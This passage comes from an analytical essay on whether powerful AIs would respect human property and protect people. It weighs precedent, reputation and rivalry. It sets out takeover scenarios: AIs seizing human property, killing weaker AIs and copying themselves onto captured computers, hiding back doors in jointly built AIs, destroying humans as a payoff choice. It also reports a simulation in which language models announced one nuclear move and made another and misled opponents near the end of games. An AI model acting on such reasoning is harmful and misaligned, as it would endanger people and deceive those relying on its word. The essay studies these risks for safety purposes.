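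He thinks the same fear would restrain AIs if they owned property under the same law as humans. He would therefore let AIs earn wages and own things once they have stable goals and while they still work alongside people. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, he does not assume that AIs will want human labour. People could live entirely on rents and dividends.

As in the domino theory, a strong party protects a weak one because it fears what the weak one's loss would set off. Assadi's main historical evidence is the Bolshevik policy of War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921 the new Russian government took over industry without compensation, requisitioned farm produce and suppressed private trade. Assadi told Filan, in *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures do not explain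 the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks also took property from the people who ran the factories and grew the grain. Taking it from people who produce nothing would do far less damage, unless it frightened producers.

How frightened would they have to be? Suppose that n equally strong AIs could divide all human property among themselves, and that humans own a share h of everything. Each AI now holds (1 − h)/n and would hold 1/n after the seizure. If the seizure also creates a probability q that each AI will later lose everything, its expected holding becomes (1 − q)/n. Leaving humans alone is then better for each AI when

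q > h.

An added risk of 3 percent is enough to protect humans if they own 2 percent of everything, but the added risk has to be above 50 percent if they own half. The fear of precedent therefore protects humans best when they are relatively poor, and Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually. The dangerous time would come earlier, if AIs became strong enough to take human property while humans still owned most property. The resources spent on fighting and the lost output would make restraint more attractive than this simple model implies, but the argument depends mostly on q.

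### The farmer and the hen

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of AI, think q would be close to zero. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?* they point out that people who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that the farmer is a thief. An AI could likewise take human property without making other AIs worry about theirs. Two AIs could promise to respect each other's belongings without agreeing that slow-thinking humans own most of the Earth.

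They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and control over all the important decisions. The city's human residents would soon hold the real power, though it is hard to say how the arrangement would end.

Assadi replies that people don't trade with animals because they can't make animals understand an offer. In an example he takes from the writer Katja Grace, ants could clean the insides of pipes for a wage if anyone could explain the job to them. AIs can talk to humans, so this barrier would not exist.

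Filan objected that people kill pigs even though a pig understands well enough that it does not want to die. Assadi answered that animals do not respect each other's lives, so they are not part of any mutual arrangement. Filan noted that Assadi's argument required the stronger party to worry about the example it was setting, but had never required the weaker party to reciprocate. People who work on AI risk know that humans may one day be the weaker party, yet Filan had the impression that most of them still eat meat. Assadi said that perhaps he should become a vegetarian again. The evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that the fear of setting a precedent is weak when the victim belongs to another species.

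Human conquests are a closer comparison. Assadi argues that conquerors rarely took everything. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility, some Indian princes kept their lands until after British rule ended, and the Mongols dropped a plan to kill the Chinese and turn their country into pasture because taxing them was more profitable. These examples give limited comfort, because in most of them the conquerors needed the conquered to farm, pay taxes or run the country, and Assadi's argument is not supposed to depend on humans being useful.

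Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything was rational. British colonists killed most of the island's people in the nineteenth century and sent the survivors to a penal settlement, where they gradually died out. He stresses that the technological gap was enormous and that the two peoples had never shared a legal system.

The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi, because they had treaties with the United States and had adopted American methods of farming. Andrew Jackson's government took their land in Georgia and sent them west anyway. Assadi calls this irrational, since it taught other tribes not to trust American promises and made later wars more costly. But while other Native Americans learned to be afraid, white landowners did not conclude that their own farms were next. Soares and Yudkowsky would expect this, because the owners with the power to object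 saw the victims as belonging to a different class.

### Where AIs would draw the line

Assadi questions whether the important line should fall between humans and AIs. He expects AIs to enter the economy gradually, because they will be far better than people at some tasks while still needing help with others. During that time, humans and AIs would work in the same organisations under the same laws. As a comparison, he says Amazon is vastly better at organising people and money than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it does not take the man's ice cream. Assadi also thinks that giving AIs no rights would make the line between humans and AIs sharper, and he cites slave revolts in which the rebels killed free people indiscriminately.

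Shared ownership could make it hard for AIs to separate human property from their own. If humans and AIs held shares in the same companies, an AI that wanted to cancel only the human shares would need registrars, courts and other shareholders to accept a new rule about who counts as an owner. Some of those shareholders might worry that the rule would later exclude them too, and an AI built from a scan of a human brain would have particular reason to worry.

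However, the ice-cream seller's safety depends not only on Amazon's respect for precedent but also on police and courts that Amazon cannot overpower. In an essay on Hanson's views, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that legal and social incentives will keep protecting humans once AIs hold most of the hard power, and thinks Hanson too readily assumes they will.

One reader commenting on the essay defended Hanson by pointing out that clever people could defeat everyone else if they united, but they never do because they have little in common as a group. AIs might likewise have too many conflicting interests to unite against humans. Another reader replied that the result for humans could be much the same even if AIs never united. The hen example supports the second reader, since farmers have never needed an alliance against hens.

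### Whether AIs could read each other's minds

Soares and Yudkowsky think that even AIs worried about theft would not have to judge each other by how they had treated humans. One AI might inspect another's internal workings to see whether it was likely to steal. If this proved too hard, AIs could redesign themselves to be easier to check, or two of them could jointly build a third that both trusted to represent them. Humans could not take part in such deals, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a swindle.

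Assadi thinks this overstates how well AIs will understand each other. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so exchanging copies would not fully reveal how another AI would behave. One party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI, and a less capable party might miss it. Even perfectly rational parties fail to strike bargains when they have secrets to keep or cannot bind their future selves. Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than people do, but he thinks they will have a reason to avoid a record of theft as long as they predict each other partly from past behaviour.

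He may well be right about the first powerful AIs, since developers still struggle to explain why today's models behave as they do. But for his argument to work, AIs must not only coordinate imperfectly but also find it hard to settle on the rule that AI property is safe and human property is not. That rule is very simple, and farmers reached a similar one about livestock without being able to see each other's thoughts.

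Whether rival AIs would have reason to protect humans may depend on how many AIs there are. When Filan asked whether reputation could replace law, Salib said that it works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly. A large economy also needs courts, so that strangers can trust one another. Someone who buys a $6,000 home battery from an unknown seller on Amazon relies partly on the seller's ratings and partly on the ability to sue. If Salib is right, an economy of millions of AIs would need a general law of property, and it might keep the one it inherited from humans. Five very powerful AIs could rely on private deals and reputation, and would have much less use for a legal system that included anyone else.

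### Which AIs would be next

Fear of setting a precedent can only deter an AI that might later be a victim itself. Assadi imagines three levels of AI above humans, with A the weakest, B in the middle and C the strongest. If B and C seized human property because humans had become useless, the A systems would see that they could be next. Filan replied that the A systems would still be doing useful work, so B and C could distinguish those who contribute from those who don't. Assadi answered that the A systems will one day be obsolete too, and will then want a rule that protects the savings of the useless.

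The strongest AI poses more of a problem. If C will never become obsolete, it has nobody to fear and can take B's property whenever it benefits from doing so, regardless of how B treated humans. B then gains nothing by setting a good example, and neither does A. The same backward induction prevents the chain store from deterring rivals when everyone knows how the game will end. In both cases, uncertainty can make cooperation possible again, because an AI that cannot rule out a stronger successor has some reason to behave well. Assadi thinks the economy could keep changing even after engineering had reached its physical limits, so no AI could be sure of staying useful.

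Assadi also suggested that weaker AIs could punish the strongest ones for attacking humans. Filan imagined an economy in which the strongest AIs do 60 percent of the work and weaker ones do 40 percent. If the weaker ones responded to an attack by striking or demanding higher wages, the strongest could easily lose more than the humans' property was worth. But Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs might kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. A human conqueror can't fill captured land with copies of himself, so conquest might tempt an AI more than it tempts a state. Assadi replied that computers are easy to break, and that weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own. Both men left open how these threats would balance out.

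### How violations could spread

An AI that seized human property might also encourage other AIs to do the same. Filan supposed that each AI had a 0.5 percent chance of taking some human property, and that after the first theft the others would have less reason to hold back. If the AIs decide independently, the chance that at least one takes property is about 39 percent with 100 AIs and more than 99 percent with 1,000. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought that AIs might police each other to protect the system they all relied on.

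The removal of the Cherokee shows how such policing can fail. Assadi said the United States should have stopped the settlers moving onto Cherokee land. Filan pointed out that it could hardly have policed Jackson, its own president. AIs would face the same difficulty if the thief were the strongest among them, or if most of them stood to gain from the theft.

Assadi thinks property rights for AIs would reduce the danger to humans but not eliminate it. He told Filan that he puts the risk of a disaster such as extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 percent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. Much of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that one AI improves itself so quickly that it far surpasses all the others, and so has no other owners to alarm. In January 2026 Assadi put the chance of such runaway software improvement at 5 to 10 percent. AI systems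 have since taken on more of the work of AI research, which is a reason to raise that estimate.

### Keeping a promise to protect humans

An AI might also defend humans because it had promised to. Suppose one AI has publicly pledged to protect people and another attacks them. Even if the first AI doesn't care about people, it may defend them so that others don't start to doubt its promises. Schelling called this the interdependence of commitments, and the United States had a similar reason to defend South Vietnam.

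The credibility argument works only if other AIs see a promise to humans as equivalent to a promise to an AI. Soares and Yudkowsky argue in *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises* that they may not. They compare a superintelligent AI to a used-car dealer who is honest with mechanics, because mechanics can check the cars, and cheats everyone else. Mechanics who knew this could still buy from the dealer without worry. They also point out that European colonists broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist, which did not stop European governments from making treaties with one another.

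Their institute has also studied how AIs might trust each other without relying on reputation. Its researchers wrote programs that could read each other's code before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. One of these programs, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. A FairBot does not need to know how its partner has behaved in the past.

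If AIs could read each other this well, an AI would gain little by defending humans for show. In Kreps and Wilson's game, a weak defender fights only because its challengers can't be sure that it is weak. If an AI's rivals could see that it didn't care about humans, it couldn't bluff in this way. It could rewrite itself so that it really would defend them, but it would need some other reason to do so.

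Reputation and precedent therefore protect humans only as long as AIs cannot fully see inside one another. This is awkward for humans, who also want to see inside AIs.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) provides some evidence on how AIs treat their reputations. Payne had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which their makers have all since surpassed. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

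On every turn, each model assessed the crisis and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced a move and chose its actual move, which could be different. The two sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that escalated further usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Occasionally, a simulated accident made a model's nuclear move more extreme than the one it had chosen.

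Some scenarios tested the credibility of alliances. In one, each model was told that allies were watching and that weakness would set off "a cascade of defections" to its rival. Others involved scarce minerals, a feared first strike or the survival of the regime. Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline.

The models managed their reputations, though not always well. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time, but once a crisis became nuclear, it usually went further than it had said it would. GPT-5.2 mostly signalled and showed restraint, and it lost all four games it played against the other models without a deadline. With a deadline, it won six out of eight, sometimes by striking late at an opponent that had learned to discount its threats. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 planned this, but an opponent that trusted its record was badly misled near the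 end of the game, when a reputation has the least future value.

Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a symbolic concession to surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest move any model made, returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, accounted for 6.9 percent of choices. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, two of them because an accident had pushed GPT-5.2's move to that level.

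Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility sped up escalation, whereas deterrence theory predicts that it would produce caution. He bases this conclusion on the games that models played against themselves.

| Players | Credibility of each side | First nuclear move | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
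| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The two Claudes fit his conclusion, but the pair with low credibility went nuclear soonest. The two copies of GPT-5.2 treated each other as credible and never went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Three games are too few to separate the effect of credibility from the models' other tendencies, especially because the Claude and GPT-5.2 games used different scenarios.

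The simulation also can't show whether AIs would come to care about credibility on their own. Payne's instructions listed credibility among one leader's main concerns and stated as fact that retreat would have consequences elsewhere, and the scoring made every gain for one side a loss for the other. The domino theory, the argument from reputation and the zero-sum reading were therefore all true by design. There were also only two players, so the watching allies existed only in the instructions and could never react. One Claude wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve", which was a fair conclusion from what it had been told. The games show how readily language models adopt Cold War reasoning when given its premises.

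Payne tested models playing states, but he did not measure their concern for the people at stake, and the fate of civilians in the disputed territory had no effect on the score. GPT-5.2 wrote that it would keep its strikes away from population centres, while Gemini threatened to destroy them. Refusing to give up territory does not necessarily protect the people who live there, as the American bombing of South Vietnam showed. An AI that defended humans in the same way could keep its promise to defend them even if few of them survived.

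### Humans as a prize

An AI might also protect humans to stop a rival from gaining them. None of the writers discussed here develops this idea, though Filan and Salib come closest in an exchange about proxy wars. Filan suggested that the superpowers' small wars may have indicated which of them would win a large one, and asked whether humans and AIs should hold small contests, perhaps just games, for the same purpose. Salib replied that uncertainty alone does not cause wars. If both sides agree that one has a 60 percent chance of winning, they can make a deal that reflects those odds. They are more likely to fight when their estimates differ and neither can prove its strength, and a small fight can then show whose estimate was right.

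The logic of credibility was applied to contests between humans and AIs, but it also applies to contests between two AIs. It would give rival AIs a reason to fight over humans even if neither valued them, because a clash over something unimportant is a safer test of strength than a direct attack on each other. People would then be living where the AIs fought.

Salib also suggests that the United States and the Soviet Union may have found it hard to settle their rivalry because only one state can be the global hegemon. AIs that wanted something that likewise could not be shared might compete over everything, including humans. If they mainly wanted energy and raw materials, they could divide those and would have less reason to compete over humans.

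Humans have denial value only if they would add to a rival's strength. They might do so as long as people run power stations, chip factories and governments, and during that time they could bargain with several AIs, as Egypt did with the superpowers. Once AIs had taken over all this work, any AI would gain little by winning humans to its side.

An AI might place a high value on denying humans to its rival and still not protect them, because it could also deny them by killing them. Let b be what the AI gains from having humans on its side, h the harm to it if a rival has them, c what it gives up to protect them, and d what it loses by destroying them, including any damage to its standing.

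| The AI's choice | Its payoff | If b = 0, h = 5, c = 1 and d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Protect humans | b − c | −1 |
| Let the rival have them | −h | −5 |
| Destroy them | −d | −0.2 |

Protecting humans is better than destroying them only when b + d > c. This condition does not include the harm h, so a fiercer rivalry makes it worse to abandon humans to the other side but doesn't strengthen the case for protecting them over destroying them. In Vietnam, by contrast, destroying the country could not have kept its territory out of communist hands.

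Humans could raise d if they were able to retaliate. Even a weak group can inflict damage before it loses, as Assadi says insurgents often do. Other AIs could also raise d if they would punish killing humans, but they would have to care about precedent, promises or people.

Rival AIs might instead agree to leave humans neutral, as the superpowers did with Austria. AIs that could read each other's minds would find such an agreement easier to keep, because they wouldn't have to fear secret violations. But they could just as reliably keep an agreement to split everything humans own. They would prefer neutrality only if taking and dividing human property was more trouble than the property was worth to them.

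### Which of the four conditions would hold

The four conditions for protection in the South Vietnamese case apply differently to precedent, reputation and rivalry.

| Condition | Precedent | Reputation | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public commitment | Holds if the same property law covers humans and AIs | Holds if other AIs know about the pledge | Unnecessary |
| Watching audience | Holds if AIs see human owners as similar to themselves | Holds if AIs see a broken promise to humans as a warning | Unnecessary |
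| No cheaper way to get the same benefit | Fails if AIs can verify that they are safe from each other | Fails if AIs can check each other's intentions directly | Fails if destroying humans costs less than protecting them |
| Success includes people's welfare | Holds in part, for people who own enough | Depends on the wording of the pledge | Fails |

Concern for precedent could protect humans for longer than the American commitment protected Saigon. Kissinger could expect the world to lose interest in Vietnam within a year or two of a settlement, but AIs that owned property would have a lasting reason to watch how others treated owners. This holds only if they regarded humans as owners too.

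Unlike American support for Saigon, property rights would also let people look after their own welfare. But these rights protect people only in proportion to what they own, and most people live mainly on their wages and have little property. If AIs did all the work, someone without savings or public support could starve even if every AI obeyed the law. Governments would have to spread ownership widely, or tax it and share the proceeds, before human labour lost its value for Hanson's comfortable retirement to include everyone.

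A pledge could cover more than property, but its terms would matter. An AI that had promised only to preserve humanity could keep its word by sheltering a few thousand people. Humans would need a promise that specified how many people it covered and how they would live, clearly enough that other AIs could check whether it was kept. They would also need to get it while they still had something to offer in return.
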